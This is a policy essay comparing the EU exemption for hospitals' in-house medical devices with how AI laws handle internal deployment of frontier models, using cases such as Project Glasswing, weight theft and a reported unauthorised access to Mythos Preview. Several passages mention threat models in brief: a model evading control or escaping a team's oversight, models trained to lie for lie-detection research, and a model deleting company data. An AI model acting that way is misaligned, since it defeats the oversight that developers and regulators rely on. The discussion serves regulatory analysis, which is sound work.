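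A diagnostic laboratory needs to receive samples and send out results, so MDCG lets health institutions share patient specimens, which are not devices, and a laboratory may analyse a sample that a patient collected at home and posted. Someone should read the result at the institution that made the device, but the institution may then send it to another hospital or to the patient.

The exemption requires the device to stay in place but allows its output to leave, with no fixed limit on how far. It excludes manufacture on an "industrial scale", but analysing many specimens does not automatically breach that limit. A laboratory could therefore in principle use a test to serve a whole country, even though it could not lawfully give that test to the laboratory next door.

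The principle applies only within the EU. Under Article 6(2), anyone who offers diagnostic or therapeutic services to patients in the EU through distance sales must use devices that comply with the regulation, even if the devices stay abroad. Only health institutions in the EU can use the in-house exemption, so a laboratory abroad cannot rely on it when it sells results from its own non-CE-marked test to patients in the EU.

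Letting test results leave the laboratory is tolerable in medicine because each result normally concerns a single patient and goes through a clinician, who can compare it with the patient's symptoms, repeat the test or disregard it. A potassium reading has no effect until somebody acts on it. These protections are imperfect, since a badly calibrated test can be wrong in the same direction for every patient, and a tired doctor may trust the number. But the harm is limited to the people whose samples the laboratory tested, and a laboratory with good records can find them.

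Liability law defines "inside" more narrowly, as the Court of Justice of the European Communities showed in *Veedfald* (2001). In 1990 a Danish hospital was preparing a kidney for transplant from one brother to another. Staff flushed it with a fluid made in another hospital's dispensary. The fluid was defective and blocked an artery, which made the kidney unusable. The local authority that owned both hospitals argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, because the fluid had not left the "sphere of control" of the dispensary and the doctors. The Court rejected this argument because the patient had to enter that sphere to receive treatment, so it did not matter whether the hospitals had made the fluid or bought it.

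Two hospitals under one owner may well be a single legal entity under MDCG's guidance, so a product like this fluid could count as staying inside under premarket review rules but as being in circulation under compensation rules. Each law can define the boundary to suit its own purpose, and AI law need not use the same boundary for every duty.

### The tests applied to AI

Under a legal-entity test, a model stops being internal when its developer gives another legal person access to it. Under a premises test, it does so when it is run or used outside the developer's own sites. Under an output test, it does so when outsiders rely on its output. EU device law has no general output test for hospitals, but the AI Act comes close to one in Article 2(1)(c), which applies to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. Pistillo notes that a recital to the Act describes outputs as including predictions,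 content, recommendations and decisions, which is broad enough to cover computer code.

The table applies the three tests to seven cases, including Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

| Case | Legal-entity test | Premises test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor works with the model | Outside if the contractor is a third party; arguable if the developer directs the work | Inside at the developer's office, outside elsewhere | Inside while the work stays with the developer |
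| A foreign subsidiary uses the model | Outside, unless the law treats the group as one entity | Outside | Inside while the results stay within the group |
| A cloud partner runs the model | Probably inside if it only hosts the model for the developer; outside if it sells access | Outside | Inside if it only hosts the model; outside if customers use the output |
| Selected organisations get restricted access (Project Glasswing) | Outside | Outside | Outside |
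| An internal model writes software that the developer sells | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| An unreleased model trains a released one | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| A thief copies the model's weights | Inside on paper, because the developer transferred nothing | Outside | Outside once the thief uses the copy |

The tests give the same result only for Project Glasswing. The premises test gives odd results in several ordinary situations, such as when a developer rents its data centres or lets engineers work from home.

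### Contractors, subsidiaries and cloud partners

Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer does not "deploy" a model by making it available to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. An outside tester's use therefore counts as internal, but a contractor's use of the model to build the company's payroll software might not, because the law does not define "third party".

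A contractor's access can matter more than this legal question suggests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one of them was reportedly a contractor for Anthropic. The company said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which in his view made a leak nearly inevitable. If he is right, the risk depends more on how many people have access than on who employs them.

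Subsidiaries raise the question of whether a corporate group is one organisation or many. Pistillo suggests that Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' use of AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, may be an example of internal deployment. The two are sister companies, so a strict legal-entity test would treat the model as having passed from one organisation to another. SB 53 defines "affiliate", but uses the term only for combining a group's revenue to determine whether a developer is large. A developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether a subsidiary in Dublin is a third party.

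In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two AI models by nationality, regardless of employer or location. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control order required the company to suspend access to the two released models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The order would have applied to a French engineer in San Francisco but not to an American colleague in Dublin. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the export controls about two weeks later and Anthropic restored access. The order concerned released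 models, but similar wording could apply to internal ones.

A cloud partner that only hosts a model is like a company that rents server space to a hospital. It stores a copy but doesn't use it for its own purposes, so the model probably still counts as inside under the legal-entity test. That changes when the partner sells access to the model. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market include offering it through a cloud service or an API (a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model).

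Access through an API is closer to an app that patients use at home, which MDCG places outside the exemption, than to a laboratory test. As with a laboratory, the software stays on the provider's server and only its outputs leave. But an API customer decides what the model does, whereas laboratory staff choose and run the test. Both fields therefore treat remote use by outsiders as external use, wherever the software runs.

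### Restricted access under Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme for securing important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Participants could use Mythos Preview directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic set a price for use and committed up to $100 million in credits to cover much of the cost.

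This use was external, even though the company called it a "gated research preview". The partners were separate legal entities that used the model to defend their own software, so the company would find it hard to invoke SB 53's exception for developing or evaluating a model. Similarly, a hospital transfers a device when it lends it to neighbouring hospitals, even if they are few and carefully chosen.

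Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the programme's roughly 50 initial partners, once they met the company's security requirements. The initial partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and many of these partners were using the model to write patches. Many of the new members maintain code that other organisations rely on. A restricted model's output can therefore reach far more people than have access to the model, in this case mostly to their benefit.

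Drawing the line at the developer's legal entity puts Glasswing in the same category as a public launch to hundreds of millions of users. That is crude, but the programme did change who controlled the model's use. Before Glasswing, Anthropic could control every use of Mythos Preview through its own staff and systems. Afterwards, it also depended on the security and judgement of some 200 other organisations.

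### Sold software, trained successors and stolen weights

When an internal model writes software that the developer sells, the model counts as staying inside under both of device law's tests. This follows the laboratory principle, but most of the reasons for tolerating that principle are missing here. A test result concerns one patient, while a software product can run on millions of machines and takes effect without anyone having to read it. An engineer may review the code before sale, much as a clinician reads a result, but in the running example some of the research model's changes go through with only automatic checks.

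The European Commission's rule on internal processes that are "essential" to a product for others is already a step towards an output test, because the rule depends on what the model contributes to, not where it runs.

An unreleased model that helps to train a released one is a similar case, with more steps in between. The released model is tested before launch, but the tests may miss faults that came from the unreleased one. If a laboratory used a faulty in-house instrument to calibrate a commercial test sold across Europe, the notified body would examine the test but might never learn of the instrument. If the internal model counts as staying inside, outsiders have no reason to ask about it, even though its most important effect may be on its successor.

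If someone steals a model, the developer has not "deployed" it in the ordinary sense of SB 53's definition, because the developer has not made it available to anyone. The thief can still run the model by copying its weights, the numerical values it acquires in training, and using enough computing power. Liability law similarly gives producers a defence if they never put a product into circulation. The Court in *Veedfald* explained that this defence mainly covers products that someone else caused to leave the manufacturing process.

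It is fair not to treat a developer whose model is stolen as a seller, but whoever now holds the model has no safety duties. SB 53 deals with theft separately, requiring a large developer's published framework to describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders and outsiders. The reporting duty is weaker, because theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

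### Whether any of the lines follows the risk

None of the three tests tracks AI risk closely, and the premises test tracks it least. The premises test made sense for reagents and machines because the people who understood a device were likely to be near the patients it affected. But engineers access an AI model over a network, and the model acts over one too. Where the weights are stored still matters for security, but it matters just as much for a released model whose weights the developer keeps secret.

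The legal-entity test depends on who is responsible, not on what a model can do, which systems it can change or how carefully people check its work. Pistillo cites AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. The company says AlphaEvolve improved Google's data centres, its chip design and the training of the agent's own underlying models. All of that can happen within one corporate group. A Glasswing partner that uses Mythos Preview to check a single program is outside the developer's group, although its use could affect much less.

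It is also somewhat unclear what must stay inside. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system as a node in an evolving network because it can alter the code and training of the other systems it works with. A hospital can identify its module, but a developer may struggle to separate the research model from the rest of the company's software.

The output test most closely follows the path that harm would take through sold software or trained successors, but it is too broad. If AI writes most of a company's code, nearly everything the company sells is the output of an internal model, and so are its press releases and replies to customers. Almost every internal model would then meet the test, so it could not pick out the dangerous ones.

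Lawmakers could narrow the rule to output that outsiders rely on and that no competent person at the developer has checked. This would give the reviewer something like the clinician's role, and it would separate the research model's closely reviewed changes from the rest. But outsiders could hardly verify the check, and an engineer skimming ten thousand lines of code provides a much weaker check than a doctor reading one result.

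### The case for a simple legal-entity line

The best argument for the legal-entity line is that people can apply it in advance. A developer usually knows whether it is about to give another organisation access, and a regulator can check contracts, invoices and access records afterwards. An output test would require both to trace a model's influence through code, research and decisions. California's legislature valued this kind of clarity elsewhere in SB 53. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers, it must consider how early and simply a company can tell whether it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria do not govern the definition of "deploy", but the reasons behind them apply equally well to it.

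Drawing the line at the legal entity also makes it clear who is answerable. While a model stays within one entity, that entity can change the model's permissions, inspect its logs and switch it off without anyone else's agreement, and a regulator knows whom to question or fine. Once several organisations have access, each can blame another, and a customer's contract may make it harder to withdraw the model quickly.

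Companies can manipulate what counts as inside by restructuring, for instance by buying a customer or moving researchers into the same subsidiary as the product team. MDCG's guidance suggests a partial remedy, which is to check for a shared organiser and quality system. An AI regulator could likewise count a subsidiary as inside only if it must follow the developer's own security rules and safety framework.

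These arguments justify setting different duties inside and outside the legal entity, but not exempting internal use from all duties. The EU's device law and SB 53 both keep some duties for internal use. In such a law, a legal-entity line can work without following risk closely, provided the duties for internal use are demanding enough for the most capable models.

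## Why hospitals are exempted, and whether the reasons fit AI developers

How light the duties on internal use can be depends on why lawmakers lightened them for hospitals. The official reason is short. As MDCG summarises it, health institutions may make devices on a non-industrial scale for patients whose specific needs no equivalent product on the market can meet. Laboratories and medical associations add other reasons when they defend the exemption or ask for a looser one. The full case has five premises:

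- **Need:** some patients need a device that nobody sells, or that nobody sells in a good enough version.
- **Scale:** a hospital makes few devices for few people, so a fault can do only limited harm.
- **Knowledge:** the makers know the patients, the data and how staff will use the device.
- **Cost:** a maker with nothing to sell cannot earn back the price of outside review, and would give up making the device if it had to pay.
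- **Other controls:** licensing, liability, accreditation and ethics review already protect the patient.

Need and cost are reasons to want the device to exist. The other premises are reasons to think it will be safe enough without assessment by a notified body. An exemption requires both kinds of reason, because a device can be badly needed and still be dangerous. A developer that cites the hospital precedent in defence of its research model also needs both.

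### No equivalent on the market

A hospital that uses the EU exemption must justify in its own records why no equivalent CE-marked device meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. MDCG gives the example of a hospital that treats children when the products on sale are meant for adults. Levels of some hormones differ so much between the two groups that the adult test is unsuitable. Another example is oestradiol, a form of oestrogen. Commercial tests can measure it in healthy women, but women with breast cancer who take aromatase inhibitors need a more sensitive mass spectrometry test. A hospital may also combine several commercial tests into one to spare patients repeated and sometimes painful sampling.

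The hospital can argue that a commercial product is not equivalent on technical, biological or clinical grounds. If a company already sells a program that ranks intensive-care patients by risk, the hospital's data team might show that it performs worse on the hospital's own patients. The hospital could not argue only that its own module is cheaper, because MDCG excludes devices that a hospital makes for purely economic reasons.

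Laboratories have some evidence that the need is real. The European Federation of Laboratory Medicine's *EFLM Position Statement* (Cobbaert, Neumaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that in-house tests can make up half or more of what laboratories offer in rare and niche testing, where companies see too little profit. BioMed Alliance's *Healthcare professionals share views as negotiations on MDR & IVDR Revision continue* (2026) makes the same point about rare diseases. Both organizations represent people who make or use these tests, but it is plausible that companies neglect products with few buyers.

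Patients' need for an in-house test does not show that review can be skipped. A child with a hormone disorder needs an accurate test, and if nobody sells one, the laboratory has no commercial product to compare its results with. The patients with the fewest alternatives may therefore gain the most from an independent check.

Regulatory review has also created some of the need for the exemption. Cobbaert and colleagues count about 9,000 tests, out of roughly 40,000, that were lost in the transition to the EU's new diagnostics regulation. To that extent, the exemption makes up for a review system that is too slow or expensive, and fixing that system might serve patients better.

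Laboratories dislike having to prove that no equivalent exists. Cobbaert and colleagues call the requirement a privilege for industry. It is due to apply to diagnostic tests only from 2030, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would drop it for them, citing their importance in public health emergencies. The requirement would stay for other devices, but a hospital could keep making and using its own for up to ten years after learning that a suitable product was on sale. Current guidance sets no such period, and under it the hospital should start moving to the commercial device. Ten years is a long time for software and could easily cover the whole working life of the intensive-care module.

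None of this is law yet. According to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), member states were still examining the text in June, and the European Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027. Parliament's health committee has since adopted a position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. If the change passes, laboratories will be able to make tests they could buy instead, and the exemption for diagnostics will have to rest on the other premises.

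An AI developer could easily pass an equivalence test, because its research model is more capable than any model on the market. In medicine, the test narrows the exemption as companies begin selling equivalent products. It would never narrow the exemption for a frontier developer, which would already be using its next model by the time competitors sold something as good. The most capable systems, which worry regulators most, would also pass the test most easily.

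It is also unclear whose need would count. MDCG refers to a group of patients who share a disease or characteristic and could benefit from the device. The research model mainly serves the company, which wants its next model sooner. Kwon and Casper describe the competitive advantage from this kind of automation as too valuable for companies to forgo. A developer could argue that better models will eventually help everyone, but that is a much weaker justification than the need of a named group of patients for a test this year. Still, MDCG excludes only *purely* economic motives, so a mixed motive might be allowed.

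Some internal uses fit the premise better. Researchers testing whether an unreleased model deceives its users have to study that model, and no product on the market can substitute for it. A security team might also need the company's strongest model to find flaws in its own systems before an attacker does.

### Small scale, and what "industrial" means for software

A hospital loses the exemption if it manufactures on an "industrial scale", a phrase that neither of the EU's device regulations defines. MDCG calls for case-by-case judgement, based on factors that include production volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process. It distinguishes "industrial" from "mass-produced", the term international regulators use for devices of a standard design that typically come from a continuous run or a uniform batch. A laboratory can therefore mix a uniform batch of reagent and stay within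 the exemption. The guidance's clearest limit is that a hospital should not make more devices than it estimates it needs. The authority can ask how many units or batches the hospital made, and why.

Using a device on few patients limits the total harm from a fault, but it doesn't lower the risk to each patient, and it makes the fault harder to find. Suppose a device injures one patient in 500. A hospital that uses it on 200 patients a year will see one injury every two and a half years on average, and staff may well attribute it to the patient's illness. A company whose device reaches 50,000 patients a year would have about a hundred injuries a year to learn from.

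The idea fits software poorly. If the hospital has 40 intensive-care beds and the module classifies each patient every fifteen minutes, it makes 3,840 classifications a day, or about 1.4 million a year, but the data team has manufactured only one program. If the same legal entity runs ten hospitals, it can install nine more copies at almost no cost without exceeding the number required.

If regulators counted copies, hospital software would almost never qualify as made on an industrial scale; if they counted classifications, it nearly always would. MDCG's remark that analysing many specimens does not by itself make a test industrial supports ignoring the number of uses, but it concerns diagnostics, where each use consumes reagent and passes through a laboratory. The number of patients who depend on the software at one time is probably a better measure than either, because a bad update affects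 all of them until someone notices, whereas a bad batch of reagent runs out.

The research model has the same feature to a greater degree. The developer trains it once and can then run thousands of copies in parallel, if it has enough computing power. Kwon and Casper add that one assessed internal system can fork into several variants, each adapted to a different job and changing separately. An inventory like a hospital's would list one device even if the company soon had twenty variants of it.

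The closest equivalent to counting production might be measuring the total computing power a developer uses to run a model, excluding training. Kwon and Casper mention a limit of this kind and think it would be harder to game than a definition based on what the model does, though it might not correspond to risk. Any such measure would put a model that writes most of a large company's code at industrial scale, but not a week-long experiment by three researchers. The premise about scale fits that experiment about as well as it fits a hospital laboratory.

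### Makers who know the patients, and staff who know the model

Laboratories often cite their local knowledge in arguing for the exemption, though the official reason does not mention it. Cobbaert and colleagues write that in-house tests mostly come from laboratories that have a strong scientific background and a particular interest in small groups of patients, and can quickly adapt a test to those patients' needs. The data team behind the intensive-care module may know that one ward enters blood pressure late on night shifts, or that the laboratory replaced an analyser halfway through the ten years of records. An outside company could mistake the effects of either for a change in the patients.

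Hospital staff do have this knowledge, but it can be lost when they leave. Five years on, the module may still be running when nobody there remembers why it gives less weight to blood pressure at night. Knowing the patients is also a different skill from designing software, and the people who built a tool are seldom the best judges of whether it works. This is the usual argument for an independent assessor, and it applies to hospitals as much as to companies.

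AI developers make a similar claim, and part of it applies to them. Their staff can read a model's logs and ask the people who trained it what a strange result means. Kwon and Casper point out that the company also controls the environment and knows who the users are, which is why it accepts weaker safeguards for internal use than it would for anonymous customers.

But those employees can also do more with the model than a customer can. Kwon and Casper note that some can change its standing instructions or connect it to other tools, so a careless prompt or a disloyal employee could lead it to cause harm. What staff know about a model also goes out of date quickly. A model the company assessed in January might receive further training and new tools every day through February and have substantially different abilities by March, whereas the hospital's module stays the same until the data team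 changes it.

A more fundamental difference is that a laboratory chooses every ingredient in its reagent, whereas a developer has to test a trained model to find out what it will do. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before widespread internal use, so it evidently did not think familiarity with the model was enough.

A better argument for developers is that early use reveals faults. Engineers who work with a model for weeks before launch will find failures that formal tests missed, and the company can fix them before customers encounter them. In one respect this argument is stronger than any a hospital can make, because the first people exposed to a new model are employees rather than patients, who are the first people exposed to the intensive-care module.

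The argument for early internal use has limits. Engineers mostly use a model for engineering, so they will find its coding errors sooner than problems with how it answers a distressed teenager. If a company doesn't plan to release a model, as was the case with Anthropic's Model 2, there are no later public users to protect. Early use also helps only if someone records the faults and acts on them. So although the argument is a good reason to let staff use a model before release, it doesn't do much to excuse the company from keeping records of what they find.

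### The cost of review

The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) calls certification, particularly of software and in-house devices, overly complex, slow and expensive, and warns that it discourages innovation. Exempt devices need no certificate, so this complaint describes what a hospital would face without the exemption. The European Commission's evaluation largely agrees about the burden, finding that compliance costs were high and often disproportionate. By December 2025 member states had designated only 51 notified bodies for general devices and 19 for diagnostics, and the shortage in the early years had delayed certification.

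A company can spread the cost of certification over its sales, but the hospital's only customer is itself. If certifying the module cost more than the module was worth to its patients, the data team would drop the project.

Small companies have much the same difficulty with cost and get no exemption. The Commission estimates that small and medium-sized firms make up around 90 percent of the European device industry, and that most of those employ fewer than 50 people. A twelve-person start-up that wants to sell a risk score to three hospitals may be poorer than any of them. The exemption also isn't limited to charities and public bodies, since the MHRA counts private hospitals as health institutions. A hospital qualifies because of its main purpose, and the cost premise does not explain why that should matter.

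Governments can also address cost more directly. The Commission proposes lower fees for micro and small manufacturers, though the Council of the European Union records that several member states worry the reductions would endanger the finances of the notified bodies. Even doctors who want less paperwork do not regard cost as a sufficient reason by itself. BioMed Alliance (2026) supports a lighter administrative burden for in-house devices but insists that simplification must not weaken safety standards.

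Delay and disclosure, rather than money, are the obstacles to review at a frontier AI developer such as Anthropic, which could afford to subsidise its Glasswing partners. Kwon and Casper describe a race in which the first company to reach transformative capabilities internally gains compounding advantages in research, so a two-month review could put a developer far behind. That explains why developers would resist review, but it does not give the public a reason to waive it, especially as Kwon and Casper think the same race tempts companies to skimp on security.

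Worry about disclosure is more reasonable, because a reviewer would see how a company trains and tests its models, and a leak could reveal years of work to competitors. Hospitals usually have less to lose from a leak. But banks, drug companies and nuclear operators already give regulators confidential information under legal protection, so the difficulty is in setting up secure arrangements and hiring reviewers who can understand the information.

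Of the medical sector's complaints, the shortage of reviewers applies best to AI developers. Medicine has had notified bodies for decades and still ran short of them when the rules changed. Frontier AI has no comparable network, so a backlog would form immediately if an outside body had to approve every new internal model and every large change to an existing one.

Kwon and Casper answer that developers should hold internal systems to the safety and security requirements they already meet for comparable external ones. For a model intended for release, this mostly means doing the same work earlier. Their answer is less persuasive for the many exploratory models that a company trains, tries out and abandons, because the company would not otherwise do this work for them.

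Those models include much of what safety researchers use. A researcher might train fifty small models to lie to test a lie-detection method, and requiring a separate outside review of each would end the study. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a badly placed line between research and deployment could discourage useful experiments. Device law handles this kind of problem by basing exemptions on purpose. The European Commission wants to extend the diagnostic exemption to laboratories that make tests only for clinical trials, provided they do not manufacture on an industrial scale or commercialise the tests.

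A similar rule for AI would cover the fifty lying models but not the research model, although the developer might well call both research. The hard cases lie in between, where a small team studies the safety of the company's most capable model. The work is small in scale and has a good purpose, but the model could do serious damage if it escaped the team's control.

### The controls that remain without premarket review

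EU device law mainly regulates products. As MDCG notes, it generally does not regulate how healthcare professionals use a device, though national law may. A hospital tool that skips premarket review is therefore still used by people and institutions that other laws regulate.

Doctors and nurses need a licence to practise, which a licensing body can revoke. Their duty to patients can require them to disregard a risk score or object to a manager's instructions. An injured patient can sue, and under the *Veedfald* ruling a hospital's owner can be liable for a defective product that never left its premises. Many laboratories are accredited, meaning outside assessors have checked their staff, equipment and procedures against a standard, usually ISO 15189. Ethics committees review research on patients but often have no role once a tool is in routine care. In Britain, the MHRA expects a designated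 officer to oversee exempt devices that move within one legal entity.

Laboratories put most weight on accreditation. Cobbaert and colleagues argue that relying on it would keep tests safe with far less paperwork, and the European Commission would remove some documentation duties for accredited institutions. In its current guidance, however, MDCG does not accept the accreditation standard, ISO 15189, as an adequate quality system for making a test on its own, because it does not cover how a laboratory manufactures the test or whether the test meets the regulation's safety requirements. MDCG seems right on this point, since a laboratory can run a badly designed test with great care. The intensive-care module lacks even the protection of accreditation, because the standard is for medical laboratories, not hospital data teams.

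The most telling criticism of these controls comes from the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine (IPEM), the British professional body for medical physicists and clinical engineers, whose members are among those likely to build in-house devices. IPEM's *Health Institution Exemption* (2019) argued that there was "a public health need for greater controls" on how health institutions make and use their own devices, and predicted that better oversight would also help innovation. EU lawmakers had reached a similar view two years earlier, when they replaced the old directives' exclusion with a conditional exemption even though doctors' licences, malpractice law and accreditation already existed.

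Software weakens the controls further. A nurse can see that a patient looks grey and breathless despite a low-risk rating, but neither she nor the doctor can see why the module gave that rating. Malpractice law depends on someone suspecting an error, and when a patient dies while waiting for help, the disease may seem to be the only cause.

An AI company has something that corresponds to each of these controls, but the match is loose.

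| Control on a hospital tool | Nearest counterpart at an AI developer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's licence and duty to the patient | Employment contracts, a safety team, personal conscience | Engineers have no licence to lose, and their formal duty is to the employer |
| Malpractice and product liability | Ordinary liability for negligence or defective products | An injured outsider may never learn that an internal model was involved |
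| Laboratory accreditation | Voluntary certification of security or management systems | Assessors look at procedures and may never examine the internal model |
| Ethics review of research on patients | A review before staff get access | The company sets the test and can overrule the result |

The missing licence matters most when someone inside the company sees a problem. A doctor who reports an unsafe tool can point to a professional duty. An engineer who worries about the research model relies mainly on whistleblower law, which is patchy. According to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns and to send monthly updates on how they are investigating them. The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on the product team who notices the model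 behaving oddly may not be covered. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent provision.

Hospitals also have patients and families on site who are not employees and can complain, ask for a second opinion or talk to a journalist. A doctor at another hospital may see the same patient a week later and question the earlier result. Kwon and Casper list comparable signals for a released AI model, such as user reports, outside research and press coverage, and observe that internal use generates none of them. Only employees see the research model at work, and they normally have to keep what they see confidential.

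Self-interest may be a stronger control at the AI developer than at the hospital. A mistake by the intensive-care module harms a patient first and the hospital only later, through its reputation or a lawsuit. If the research model corrupts the company's code or deletes its data, the company is harmed first. Anthropic's early review of Mythos Preview served its interest in avoiding such damage. Self-interest gives much less protection when the harm falls on people outside the company, or when the fault stays hidden until the next model has gone on sale.

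## What exempt makers must do in return

Licences, lawsuits and self-interest leave gaps in both fields, and lawmakers have tried to fill some of them by attaching conditions to unreviewed use. The conditions for hospitals are in Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation and mostly concern the device itself. They have applied in full to general medical devices since 26 May 2021, and the Commission's proposed changes are not yet law. AI developers' duties mostly concern their plans and reports, and come from state laws in California and New York and from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

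### What the hospital has to produce

The intensive-care module must meet the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the regulation. MDCG expects the hospital to manage risk throughout the device's life and to keep updating its comparison of benefits and risks. The risks include those to staff and those from errors in use, such as a nurse mistaking a blank field for a low-risk rating.

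The hospital also needs data showing that the module performs well enough for its purpose, given the current state of the art. Suppose the data team tests the module on 2,000 intensive-care stays excluded from its training data, and 100 of the patients had a cardiac arrest. If the module rated six of those 100 as low risk an hour before the arrest, the team would have to record the figure, explain why the benefits outweigh such misses, and say what protects those patients. One safeguard might be a written instruction that a nurse's concern always overrides the rating. Annex I also covers instructions and a serial number or equivalent, which for software would be a version number.

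The hospital must make and use the module under a quality management system, though the system need only cover the parts of the hospital involved. MDCG suggests using the regulation's list of requirements for commercial manufacturers' systems as a guide. The module's written procedures would state who may change the code, who approves a new version, what the team does when the laboratory replaces an analyser, and how to find out whether a company has started to sell an equivalent.

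The technical documentation must describe the manufacturing facility and process, design, performance data and intended purpose in enough detail for the authority to judge whether the module meets Annex I. These headings suit a reagent better than a program. The ten years of patient records are probably the closest equivalent to a raw material, so a sensible file would explain where they came from and which patients they leave out. The EU requires this documentation for general devices in every risk class. For diagnostic tests, it requires the documentation only in the highest class, unless national law goes further.

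The hospital must then publish a declaration that identifies itself and its in-house devices. MDCG offers a model form, and an entry for the module might look like this:

| Device | Type | Risk class | Intended purpose | Requirements fully met? | Justification if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care risk module, version 2.3 | Medical device | III | Rank adult intensive-care patients by risk of deterioration | No | Display does not yet show the age of each blood result; staff check this in the patient record |

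A hospital may lawfully declare that its device falls short of some requirements if it gives a reasoned justification, and no outside body has to accept that justification before the device goes into use. But the declaration is public, so a patient's family or a journalist could find it and ask about the unmet requirements.

An authority can ask for much more than the declaration contains. It can request the design and safety data, the expected benefit and the reasons for not buying a commercial product when the module goes into service, and can also ask about performance, complaints, incidents and corrections once the module is in routine use. The hospital has to review its experience with the module and correct any faults. If version 2.3 misreads one monitor, good records would let the hospital find the patients whose ratings were wrong.

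Article 5(5) sets no deadline for reporting an incident to the authority. MDCG advises hospitals to check whether national law sets one, and whether it requires them to notify the authority when they start using a device. An EU country may also restrict the manufacture and use of any particular type of in-house device. A government that lost confidence in in-house risk scores could therefore stop hospitals from using them, without waiting for EU law to change.

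*Action thématique logiciels in-house* (2023), a report by Belgium's medicines and devices agency (AFMPS), explains that a hospital that fails to meet any of the exemption's conditions must comply with the whole regulation as an ordinary manufacturer. For most software, that means going to a notified body.

### What developers owe for internal use

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on large frontier developers. These companies have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and their corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including internal use, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside assessors. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it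 must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. If the research model only slows the company's work by writing bad code, that harm falls outside the definition.

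Developers must file a separate report on a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) objects that even a mandatory report need contain only "the scantest of information".

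New York's RAISE Act contains most of the same duties but has not yet taken effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to it in March 2026. According to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), the amendment added reporting and registration requirements and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to handle them. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to disclose an incident. New York also adopted the quarterly summaries of internal risk, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the wording.

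In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies how developers that sign it will fulfil them. Kwon and Casper find that the code requires a detailed report on a model when the developer places it on the market, but covers internal systems mainly through a high-level safety and security framework. Maheshwari and colleagues interpret the code as requiring risk reports for internal use as well. The disagreement may matter less than it appears, because under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that integrates a model into an internal system may already have placed it on the market.

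| | Hospital, Article 5(5) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Annex I of the regulation | Developer's own published framework | Developer's own published framework | Developer's own framework, following the code |
| Regular reports on internal use | None in Article 5(5); information on request | Confidential summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Much the same as California | Framework; detailed report once the model is on the market |
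| Incident reports | Left to national law | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Serious incidents at any point in the model's life |
| Changes to the device or model | Hospital evaluates and documents critical changes | No definition of changes that require a new disclosure between reports | No definition of changes that require a new disclosure between reports | New assessment after a material change, which the developer defines |
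| In force | May 2021 for general devices | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025 |

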